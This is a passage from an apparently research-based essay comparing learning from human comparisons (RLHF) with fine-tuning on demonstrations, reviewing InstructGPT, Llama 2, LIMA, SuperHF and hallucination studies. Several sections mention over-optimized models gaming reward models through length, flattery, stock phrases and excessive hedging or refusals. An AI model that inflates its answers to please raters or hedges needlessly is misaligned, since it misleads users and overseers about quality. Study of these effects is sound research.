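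Even a tie is surprising, because the refinements were worse. They dealt with the main point of the critique 57% of the time, while the annotators' summaries did so 74% of the time without the critique as a guide. One possible reason for the tie is that a model learns more easily from text that another model wrote. Before training on either set, GPT-3 already gave the refinements a higher probability than the annotators' summaries. The critiques also contributed less than the headline result suggests. When asked to improve its summary without a critique, the model produced a better one 59% of the time. It did so 64% of the time with the critique, and 69% when the best of five such refinements was chosen.

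### Comparisons against the same people's writing

In the 2023 study, the researchers also trained a reward model on the annotators' comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from an off-the-shelf GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The table gives results from the second evaluation. Its last column is the annotators' total time at the average pace above.

| Method, with 5,000 posts | Beat the annotators' summaries | Annotators' time |
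|---|---|---|
| SFT on the annotators' summaries | 35.4% | 272 hours |
| SFT on refinements | 36.0% | 253 hours |
| Best-of-64 with the reward model | 45.1% | 85 hours |
| SFT on refinements, then best-of-64 | 50.8% | 339 hours |

The comparisons did almost ten points better than the demonstrations with less than a third of the labor, and the same people supplied both. This result is the closest these summarization studies come to the baseline that was missing in 2020.

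The comparison is confounded, however. The two methods started from different models because OpenAI did not allow outsiders to tune the instruction-following one. That model was not better on its own, since in the first evaluation it beat the annotators' summaries 22.5% of the time, less often than GPT-3 after SFT. A larger problem is that the SFT models generated one sample at full randomness, while the other method drew 64. Stiennon and colleagues had found that summaries improve when the model always takes its most probable next token, and they evaluated their SFT models that way. A similar setting might have closed part of the gap without additional human labor.

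Length could also explain some of the lead. In a smaller test, the researchers compared rules for picking one refinement out of five. The reward model's pick beat a random one 63% of the time, and the longest refinement did so 65% of the time. The published win rates are not corrected for length.

The two groups of raters also had somewhat different tastes. A reward model trained on the new annotators' comparisons predicted 73% of their later choices but only 62% of the choices made by Stiennon and colleagues' labelers. The 1.3B reward model from 2020 predicted 64% of the new annotators' choices, although it was trained on more than ten times as many comparisons. The summaries in the two sets came from different models, so taste is not the only possible cause. But a win rate from one group of raters is a poor guide to another group's preferences, which weakens any comparison between the studies,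 including that of the 72% and the 70% above.

The best system in the 2023 study matched the annotators but did not surpass them. The annotators had mostly compared model summaries worse than what they could write, so their labels were useful without requiring them to recognize summaries better than their own. This fits the careful writer in the selection model, whose comparisons only brought the policy back to his own level. If that is what happened, preferences beat imitation here without any judging advantage. Alternatively, the annotators may have had a judging advantage that 5,000 comparisons and 64 samples were too few to reveal. The researchers did not ask the annotators to rank summaries better than their own, which would have been necessary to distinguish these explanations.

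## Instruction-following models and laboratory practice

Summarization is a single task with short outputs, whereas a chat assistant has to handle whatever its users type. The main early study of preference feedback for assistants also fixed a weakness of the 2020 summarization work, which took its demonstrations from Reddit posters but its comparisons from paid labelers.

### One team that wrote, ranked and evaluated

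In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 at three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, to produce the InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI, screening candidates on how well they recognized harmful content and how often they agreed with the researchers. The same pool of contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the models' outputs and did the main evaluations. The paper describes the group's work as a whole, so an individual labeler may not have done all three jobs.

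The labelers wrote some of the prompts, and OpenAI's customers typed the rest into a public test page. The table shows the number of training prompts at each stage.

| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

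A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. The 33,207 rankings therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But the pairs within a ranking contain heavily overlapping information. Four outputs can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a ranking of four carries at most 4.6 bits of information, compared with up to six bits for six independent comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a ranking at once.

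Labelers then compared answers from the 175B InstructGPT model with answers from other models of the same size.

| Alternative | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71% |
| SFT on the labelers' demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

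Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

The FLAN and T0 models each learned from roughly a million examples but did worse than the SFT model, which learned from fewer than 13,000. The extra examples didn't help much because the public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, and those made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

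### How strong the SFT baseline was

A similar mismatch weakened the SFT model in the main comparison. The test prompts came from customers, but 89% of the SFT prompts came from labelers. The reward model was trained on almost 19 times as many customer prompts as the SFT model, and the reinforcement learning stage used another 31,144. Part of InstructGPT's lead may therefore come from training on more prompts like those in the test. The number of demonstrations also overstates their variety, because the researchers made several training examples from a single labeler-written instruction by pairing it with different sets of worked examples.

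The study has no SFT baseline trained on extra demonstrations bought with the money spent on rankings. If ranking six answers takes about as long as writing one, the rankings took 2.6 times as much labor as the demonstrations. The study also has no best-of-n baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward model's choices and how much from reinforcement learning.

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline, which represents learning from demonstrations alone, was stronger than plain imitation in one respect, because comparisons helped select it. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes over the demonstrations, although it began to overfit after one, because further passes raised both its reward model scores and its human ratings. They then chose the final version using the reward model, which was trained on comparisons.

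### Whether the labelers needed a judging advantage

Training labelers agreed 73% of the time, which corresponds to an r of at most about 0.8 in the selection model. If evaluators are that reliable and the two policies vary equally in quality, a 73% win rate means that InstructGPT's average answer was about 1.1 standard deviations better than the SFT model's. The judge with r = 0.6 gained about that much by picking the best of 16 samples, and the result was no better than the demonstrators' own better work. This rough calculation shows that a large win over SFT doesn't require labelers to recognize answers better than the good ones they sometimes write themselves.

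Most of the outputs that labelers ranked came from SFT models, which imitate the labelers' own writing. Labelers also generally had instructions to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked, so the data left out many of the cases where they would have had to judge beyond their skill.

However, the mix of tasks suited judging more than demonstrating. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests, and Leike and colleagues expected judging to be easier than producing when a task has many possible outputs, as these do.

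The labelers also passed on a shared preference. The researchers had told them to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and InstructGPT learned to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction caused this. If so, averaging more labelers' rankings would not have removed the error, because they all followed the same instruction.

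Reinforcement learning also made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a decline the win rates did not reflect. The researchers recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text.

### The Llama 2 argument

In *Llama 2* (2023), their paper on training the language models of that name, Meta's researchers tried to explain why comparisons work so well. Many of them had at first preferred written annotation because it carries a denser signal, but they changed their minds during the project.

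One reason preference feedback can beat imitation is consistency. Even good annotators vary a lot in how they write, and a model trained to imitate them also learns to write like their worst examples. People are "arguably less subject to discrepancy" when they compare two outputs, so a reward model quickly learns to give bad answers low scores, and training removes those answers.

The other argument is that an SFT model can write no better than its most skilled annotators. A model that samples freely may produce answers that none of them would have thought of, and people can still judge which of two such answers is better, just as someone who can't paint can criticize a painting. The researchers conclude that RLHF is the main reason language models have overtaken annotators at some tasks.

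The claim about consistency assumes that imitation is limited by the annotators' average work, while the claim about reach assumes it is limited by their best. Removing bad answers closes part of the gap between average and best. If quality follows a normal distribution, discarding the worst quarter of outputs raises the average by 0.42 standard deviations. Anyone who can recognize poor work could do this, so only the claim about reach requires judging to be easier than demonstrating.

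Meta's evidence for the claim about consistency is fair but indirect. The researchers found that demonstrations from different vendors led to markedly different models, so annotators' writing does vary in ways that matter. They also found that successive versions of the chat model received fewer low scores from the reward models. But the chat model had been trained to raise those scores, so they would have risen even if quality had not. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 compare their model with ChatGPT. GPT-4 preferred their latest version more than 60% of the time, a smaller lead than their own reward models gave it. The lead was smaller still with human raters, for whom the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

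This evidence doesn't measure whether people agree more when they compare answers than when they write them. The researchers did measure agreement among the raters in their evaluations, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for helpfulness and from 0.70 to 0.95 for safety, and was lowest when the two models were about equally good. The helpfulness reward model predicted annotators' choices 63% of the time overall, 81% when the annotator had called one answer "significantly better", and 55% when the difference was negligible. Comparisons were reliable for large differences and close to guesswork for small ones, which is enough for filtering out bad answers but may not be for ranking excellent ones.

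In the selection model, the gain from judging is c(n)·r·s, where s is the spread in the imitator's outputs. Variation among writers increases s, so careless demonstrators give the judges more to choose from while also lowering the SFT model's average. Comparisons will therefore look especially valuable after uneven demonstrations, even if the judges are no better than usual.

The evidence that preference feedback can take a model beyond its annotators is thinner. The researchers examined 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that the SFT model's answers were often competitive with those the annotators had written. That suggests the SFT model had come close to its demonstrators, but it doesn't show that anyone could judge answers that were better than the demonstrators' own. The researchers cite two outside studies of models that surpass annotators, and their own human evaluations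 compared the chat model with other companies' models. To test the claim, they would have had to compare its answers with those of their best writers.

### A thousand chosen answers

If imitation limits performance so severely, a model trained on a small number of demonstrations should perform much worse than models trained on feedback. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, on 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They hypothesized that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it what format to answer in.

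LIMA's 1,000 training examples included 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a research dataset. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts and could call a tie.

| Other model | LIMA's answer better or as good | Other model's answer better |
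|---|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, RLHF) | 65% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic, feedback from an AI) | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, RLHF) | 43% | 57% |

The second column counts ties for LIMA, which makes LIMA look somewhat stronger than it was. The result is still remarkable for 1,000 examples. LIMA also beat a model fine-tuned from the same 65B network on 52,000 automatically generated demonstrations. Since only the fine-tuning data differed, this is good evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters more than their number.

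The comparison with DaVinci003 is much weaker evidence about demonstrations versus preferences, because the two models had different pretraining. LIMA may have won because LLaMA was a better starting point. The comparison with Claude has the same problem. Claude, with 52 billion parameters, was smaller than LIMA but won 54% of the time. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Different groups wrote the test and training prompts, but the researchers acknowledge that the two groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions.

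LIMA's demonstrations had also passed through human judges. For Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues took the highest-scoring questions and the top answer to each, provided it had a score of at least 10. They picked the stories by hand from Reddit's most upvoted posts. Public votes had therefore helped select at least 550 of the 1,000 demonstrations, a kind of best-of-n with people as both writers and judges. The wikiHow articles had been heavily moderated. The choice of when to stop training also depended on judgment, because the usual automatic measure didn't track quality and the researchers picked a version by looking at its answers to 50 prompts.

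They also measured the effect of this selection. They trained one 7B model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed their filters and another on 2,000 that had not. ChatGPT graded both models' responses on a scale from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher. The filters covered style and length as well as votes, so votes alone may account for less than half a point.

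LIMA shows that a developer can build a good assistant without a reward model. It doesn't show that judging adds nothing to demonstrations, because people had judged and selected most of its training examples. It also clearly shows that better demonstrators raise the limit on what imitation can achieve. The top answer on Stack Exchange probably comes from someone who knows the subject well, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had to answer whatever came up.

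### What comparisons cost at scale

Meta's researchers stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and then collected about 1.4 million comparisons. They describe reinforcement learning as highly effective given its "cost and time effectiveness" but give no prices. The length of the texts suggests that the comparisons were cheap individually but not in total. The conversation so far and one answer averaged about 800 tokens, and the second answer added about 230, for a total of roughly 770 words. At 240 words a minute, an annotator would need just over three minutes to read them, about three times as long as Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took to compare two short summaries. Reading all 1.4 million comparisons would take about 75,000 hours. The demonstrations would have cost as much only if each had taken more than two and a half hours to write.

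The estimate ignores the time annotators spent writing prompts and double-counts any text they had already read earlier in the same conversation. Still, the comparisons almost certainly took far more labor than the demonstrations, so Llama 2's chat model used much more annotation labor than the SFT version it improves on.

The annotators wrote a prompt, received answers from two versions of the model, chose the better one and marked how much better it was. The researchers collected these choices in weekly batches, using answers from the latest versions, to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed. They had judged that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough, but the reward models were still improving with more preference data when the project ended.

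Comparisons are also only as informative as the outputs being compared. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe. The annotator could pick the less bad one, but unlike a demonstration, that choice did not show the model what a safe answer would look like.

Reinforcement learning also takes more computing than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the 175B InstructGPT, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), and reinforcement learning took 60. Both are small next to the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

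In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found a way to get much more out of each comparison. Using a 9-billion-parameter model, they compared an offline method with an online one. In the offline method, a developer collects all the comparisons from the SFT model's outputs, fits a reward model and then trains the policy. Their online method alternates between collecting comparisons and training in small steps.

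1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. A reward model with 100 slightly different scoring heads estimates, for each pair of answers, how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other.
3. The rater sees the pair on which the heads disagree most.
4. The choices update the reward model, which then updates the policy before the next 64 prompts.

When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, one possible pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between them would teach the model almost nothing. The method instead prioritized pairs such as "positive" and "Neutral". With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the offline method's performance with 200,000.

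These comparisons used a simulated rater instead of people. The rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model that had learned from real human feedback, and the reward model also scored the final policies. It chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which real raters may not follow when both answers are very good. Real raters would also have to return each batch of 64 choices before the next could begin, about 310 times in a row, which is harder to organize than Meta's weekly batches. The headline gain of 1,000 times is a projection that compares a million online choices with a billion offline ones, 5,000 times as many as the offline runs used.

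The tenfold gain still matters for the equal-budget question. If it holds with human raters, earlier studies that collected comparisons offline underestimated how useful a comparison can be, and trials that found demonstrations more useful for the same money would need repeating.

### Who supplies the labels

Developers have long had models write some of the demonstrations. Until its fourth round of RLHF, Llama 2 relied on rejection sampling, which combines best-of-n with imitation. The largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned on those answers as if people had written them. The smaller chat models learned from the same answers. For safety, the researchers added an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to a hostile prompt, recorded the answer and trained the model to give that answer without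 the instruction. They did this only when the reward model scored the new answer above the model's original answer.

In such a pipeline, the line between imitation and preference mostly disappears. The training objective in those early rounds was that of SFT, and the human contribution was the comparisons behind the reward model. (In some trials, demonstrations written by a stronger model have even beaten feedback from an AI judge.)

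Cai and Li (2025) report in *Users as Annotators* that the major companies employ full-time annotators to label preferences, which is expensive and limits how much data they can collect. Users now ask about so many subjects that these annotators may not know enough to judge the answers. ChatGPT therefore sometimes shows users two answers to their own question and asks which they prefer.

Cai and Li argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. This seems right for some requests, since someone who asks for a wedding speech knows the couple and someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it. It seems wrong for medical questions, which people usually ask because they don't know the answer. They can tell which reply is clearer but often not which is correct.

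Users also have no reason to choose carefully. Cai and Li model this with a number η between 0 and 1 that measures how attentive a user is. If a share p of all people would prefer model A's answer to model B's, the user picks A with probability

1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

A fully attentive user (η = 1) picks A as often as people in general would, and one with η = 0 picks at random. η can't be determined from the labels alone. A user who picks A 60% of the time may have η = 1 if 60% of people prefer A, or η = 0.2 if everyone does. Cai and Li therefore assume that the developer knows how often A is really better, and they suggest that engineers or language experts could establish this from a few dozen samples. The user also has to supply about 100 labels before a rate of 60% is two standard errors above chance. The method filters out careless users, but an attentive user who prefers a confident wrong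 answer would pass.

For some tasks, developers no longer need human feedback. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey covers two extensions of RLHF that replace it, one in which another model supplies the preferences and one in which a program verifies the output. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem or run a piece of code. People also find these tasks the easiest to judge, because the result is visible. As programs take them over, people will increasingly compare work whose quality they have to infer, where their own skill matters most.

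### Why practice cannot isolate a cause

Developers with a great deal of money at stake keep buying comparisons, which is evidence that comparisons are worth buying but poor evidence about why. A developer would shift spending from demonstrations to comparisons if annotators judged better than they wrote, but also if judging were merely quicker, if scoring were easier for networks to learn than writing, or if imitation taught models to guess at facts they didn't know.

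The order of the stages makes this worse. Meta's researchers shifted their effort to comparisons after seeing that the SFT model's answers often matched the annotators'. They therefore measured the value of comparisons when more demonstrations from the same people had the least left to add. Any method introduced then, including demonstrations from better writers, would have looked good next to more demonstrations from those annotators.

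Between the five RLHF versions of Llama 2, the researchers collected new comparisons and prompts, trained new reward models, changed which samples they learned from and eventually added a second learning algorithm. Training the third version only on samples from the second made it worse at writing rhymes than its predecessors. Performance still improved overall, so the overall trend can't show the effect of any one change.

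Comparing companies helps even less, because the pretrained model, annotators and budget all vary along with the method. A developer could learn more by continuing to buy demonstrations from its best writers after switching to comparisons, with the same prompts and budget for both, and training a model on each kind of data from the same SFT model. The InstructGPT and Llama 2 projects had the staff for such a trial, but neither included one.

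## Other explanations for the gain over supervised fine-tuning

Even if OpenAI or Meta had run that trial and the comparisons had won, the labelers might have judged no better than they wrote, because at least five other mechanisms could produce the same result. Copying may teach a model to guess at facts it doesn't have. Small copying errors may build up over a long output. Comparisons may show the model its mistakes, which demonstrations leave out. Preference training may only make the model's better outputs more frequent. Raters may also prefer outputs that are longer and smoother but no better.

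### Facts the model doesn't have

In a 2023 talk on truthfulness, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave an example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, of a fine-tuning question that asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with "Solo" as the correct answer. This teaches the model to answer from what it knows if it learned the fact in pretraining, but to make up a plausible title if it didn't. Conversely, training the model to say "I don't know" to a question it could have answered teaches it to withhold knowledge.

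Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expands this into a case for RLHF. People who write demonstrations can't avoid the problem, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. When the model's own answers are scored, made-up answers mostly turn out wrong and score badly, so over time the model should rely on what it has learned or decline to answer. Goldberg limits the argument to questions the model has to answer from memory. He expects SFT to work well for summaries and other tasks where the prompt contains the information.

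This mechanism can work even when judging is no easier than demonstrating. The person who wrote "Solo" as a demonstration could also mark "Solo" right and "Rogue One" wrong. Both tasks use the same knowledge, but when he marks the model's attempt, that attempt shows what the model has learned.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the first half of the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. The researchers prompted the pretrained model repeatedly with trivia questions and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown examples did almost no harm if training stopped after five to ten passes, when accuracy on separate questions peaked,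 but they did a lot of harm after 50 passes. Between those two points, the accuracy of a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8% on the test questions, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on those the pretrained model had always answered correctly.

A developer can avoid most of this damage by stopping training early. That matters for InstructGPT because its SFT baseline went through the demonstrations 16 times.

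Losing known facts is not quite what Schulman described, though. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts to find out why fine-tuning makes them forget. Some facts were about entities with name-like labels, such as a city called Bergadena, and others were about entities labeled with random identifiers. If fine-tuning taught a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should do equal damage. Learning about name-like entities made the model forget real facts, and it forgot more as the number of these entities grew. The random identifiers did almost no harm, even with a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

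They count an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, whereas Schulman and Goldberg worry about questions it could never answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested such questions in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. When every training example had its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples had "I don't know" as their answer, the model increasingly said "I don't know" instead. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were unrelated to familiarity, the model's "I don't know" answers were too. On questions beyond its knowledge, the model gave the kind of answer it had seen in the unfamiliar training examples, which supports Schulman's account.

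Kang and colleagues then showed that reinforcement learning doesn't fix the problem automatically. They trained models with two reward rules, both of which gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. One rule also gave −3 for declining to answer, and the other gave 0. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess scores 2 × ¼ − 3 × ¾ = −1.75 on average. That is better than declining under the first rule and worse under the second, so models trained with the first rule learned to guess, and those trained with the second learned to decline. Under the second rule, answering scores better than declining only if the model is right more than 60% of the time.

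The reward model can also lack the facts. For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues used an automatic fact-checker to label the data for two reward models. One learned from text by GPT-3.5, which includes true statements that Llama 2 can't verify, so this reward model overrated unfamiliar claims. The other learned from Llama 2's own samples, where unfamiliar claims are mostly false. The table shows the average share of true facts in the final models' outputs.

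| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's text | 64% | 80% |

If the fault lies in the demonstrations, better-chosen demonstrations should also fix it. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each demonstration into single claims, quizzed the pretrained model on each one, and had another model rewrite the demonstration without the claims the pretrained model couldn't recall. They then did SFT on the rewritten text and compared the result with the published stages of OLMo 3, an open 7B model whose developers followed SFT with DPO and then reinforcement learning on answers a program can check. The table shows results when models wrote biographies of 500 people.

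| OLMo 3 7B after | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Developers' SFT and DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| Developers' SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |
| Becker and colleagues' ordinary SFT | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| Becker and colleagues' SFT on known claims | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

SFT on known claims did about as well as SFT followed by DPO on the share of claims supported, but it stated far fewer true facts. On a second benchmark of 500 varied entities, SFT on known claims had 82.7% of claims supported, compared with 76.6% to 78.5% for the three official stages. The two projects used different training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

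Becker and colleagues ran a controlled test on another model, Qwen 3 4B, changing only the share of known claims in the demonstrations. When all of those claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Most of the benefit therefore seems to require removing nearly every unknown claim, which no human writer could do without testing the model first.

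One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that the SFT model in the InstructGPT study invented facts less often than the RLHF model. But Ouyang and colleagues counted invented facts on tasks where the prompt contained the information, and Goldberg expects SFT to do well on those tasks.

### Errors that build up

A learner that copies a demonstrator sees only the situations the demonstrator reached. If it makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

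Ross and Bagnell gave a bound for this in 2010. Suppose a task has T steps, the copier errs with probability ε at each step while it is still where the demonstrator would be, and each bad step costs at most 1. In the worst case, an error at step t ruins every step from t to the end, which costs T − t + 1. Adding up ε(T − t + 1) over all the steps gives εT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than εT². So

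J(copier) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. With an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, the copier loses about 0.1 if errors don't spread, while the bound allows a loss of 10. The extra loss can grow only in proportion to T if the learner acts for itself and the expert then shows what to do in the situations it reached.

Preference training uses the learner's own outputs, which might explain part of its gain over supervised fine-tuning regardless of how well the raters judge. If so, the gain should grow with the length of the task. In the T-REX experiments, where a game can run for thousands of steps, the imitators did score below the demonstrations' average in every game.

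In language, compounding errors explain less. Going from a 48-token summary to a 230-token chat answer makes the bound on these errors about 23 times larger, yet feedback already improved the short summaries a great deal. A language model also has more chances to recover from an error than a car on a road does. In 2019, He et al. argued that language models often correct themselves after errors. But Zhang, Press et al. found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) that a model that starts with a wrong answer will often invent false claims to justify it, even though it can often recognize those claims as false when it sees them separately.

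A test of this account should let the learner train on its own outputs without anyone comparing them. Agarwal and colleagues came close in 2023. They had a small model write text and learn, token by token, from what a larger model would have written next. The small model followed instructions better than it did after supervised fine-tuning. Because the larger model supplied corrections instead of preferences, this gain came from the small model's practice on its own outputs and not from judging.

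### Evidence about mistakes

Unlike a demonstration, a comparison shows the learner a worse answer as well as a better one. Goldberg points out that, in learning theory, negative feedback makes a learner much more powerful. When a learner sees only examples, a careless teacher can mislead it by leaving out the ones that matter. The teacher has to reveal the learner's mistakes if the learner can propose its own answers and find out whether they are right.

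SFT provides some negative evidence, because probabilities must add up to 1 and raising the probability of the demonstrated word lowers that of every other word. But a harmless synonym becomes less likely along with a false date. By contrast, when a rater rejects an output the model wrote, the feedback counts against an error the model actually makes.

A rater can supply this kind of evidence even if he judges no better than he writes. If he would never end an embarrassing story with "What should I do?", his demonstrations won't show the model that this ending is a mistake. As a rater, he only has to recognize the mistake when the model makes it.

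If negative evidence matters, training on the winners alone should do worse than training on winners and losers. Misra and colleagues' results with partial edits to summaries, where DPO kept more of its benefit than SFT, give this some support. In *SuperHF*, however, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on only the preferred answers from 49,516 comparisons, and further reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on both winners and losers raised the average reward only marginally. This is weak evidence against the account, because the same reward model measured the result and the reinforcement learning was unstable. Experiments that give both methods the same pairs are a better test.

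### Making good outputs more frequent

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. The policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty for drifting is

π\*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Mukobi and colleagues derive it as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. An ideal RLHF policy therefore produces nothing that the SFT model could not produce. It multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that depends on its score.

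For example, suppose the SFT model can write only three summaries of a post.

| Summary | Reward | SFT model | Policy with β = 1 | Policy with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 40% | 13% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 39% | 35% |
| C | 2 | 5% | 21% | 52% |

The average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81 and then to 1.38, although the model has learned no new summary. With no penalty, the best policy writes C every time. Mukobi and colleagues note that this collapse onto one output is common in practice. They measured how similar a model's outputs were to one another as a warning sign of collapse, and found that a penalty for drifting made the outputs much less similar but lowered the reward somewhat.

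If this account is right, preference training reduces variety, and a developer can get part of the gain without raters by sampling less randomly from the SFT model. The Reddit summaries did improve with less random sampling, so comparing against an SFT baseline that samples at full randomness overstates the benefit of feedback.

Reweighting needs a judge with a positive r, but he may only need to tell his own good work from his average work. That ability counts as a judging advantage only if imitation can at best match the demonstrator's average.

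The account also explains less under heavy optimization. After the millionfold shift in the Reddit study, the policy's typical summary is one the SFT model could in principle already produce, but nobody would have found it in a few dozen samples. Rewarding such summaries correctly may well require raters who can rank summaries that are better than the ones they could write.

### Length and style

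Raters in a hurry may mistake a long, fluent answer for a thorough one. The reward model then learns to reward length, and the policy learns to write longer answers. The win rate rises even if the raters can't tell which answer is better in any other respect.

Length accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and SFT in the Reddit study, and for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better legal work. With the lawyers' estimated bias of 13.3 points toward length, a policy that wrote longer answers of the same quality would win about 63% of comparisons with the SFT model, which many developers would count as a success.

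Style can work in the same way. In his course on RLHF, Lambert lists recurring signs of over-optimization in early chat models, including stock phrases such as "Certainly!", repetition, hedging, excessive apologies and flattery. According to The Decoder, Schulman said in his talk that RLHF relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labelers sometimes lack the information to check a claim.

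If length and style explain a gain, it should shrink when researchers compare outputs of equal length or measure quality without asking for an overall impression. It should also shrink when the demonstrations have the style that raters like, which developers can arrange by, for example, asking writers for longer answers. Some gains survive such checks. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the better of the two reinforcement learning models stated at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, according to a fact-checker that doesn't reward fluency. The Atari agents raised their game scores, which don't depend on style. Open-ended chat usually has no equivalent check, so length and style are hardest to rule out where developers rely most on win rates.

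### Judgment or reinforcement learning

Unlike SFT, RLHF has the model learn from its own samples, uses a judge to score them, and trains with reinforcement learning. Researchers have removed these differences one at a time.

An experiment by Becker and colleagues removed the judge. For factual questions they replaced the human demonstrations with answers that the pretrained model had written, and did SFT on those. On biographies, 34.0% of the resulting model's claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after SFT on the human answers. When they checked the pretrained model's answers against Wikipedia and kept only the supported claims, the figure rose to 37.8%, and to 42.3% when they also had the model write longer drafts before the check. The model's own samples were no help until something judged them. (The judge here was another language model with access to an encyclopedia.)

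*SuperHF* removed the reinforcement learning. It repeats a short loop:

1. The current policy writes, for example, 16 answers to a prompt.
2. A reward model fitted to human comparisons picks the best one.
3. The policy takes one step of supervised training on that answer, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Mukobi and colleagues compared *SuperHF*, which uses supervised training on samples chosen by a reward model, with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that most RLHF uses. Both methods used LLaMA 7B and the same reward model. *SuperHF* reached a higher average reward, but GPT-4 rated the two methods' answers about equally. In sweeps over training settings, 85% of the *SuperHF* runs increased the reward, while only 15% of the PPO runs did and 37% diverged. The higher reward may therefore be due more to a fragile PPO implementation than to supervised training. GPT-4's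 similar ratings are more informative, since they suggest that the algorithm added little once the judge had chosen the samples.

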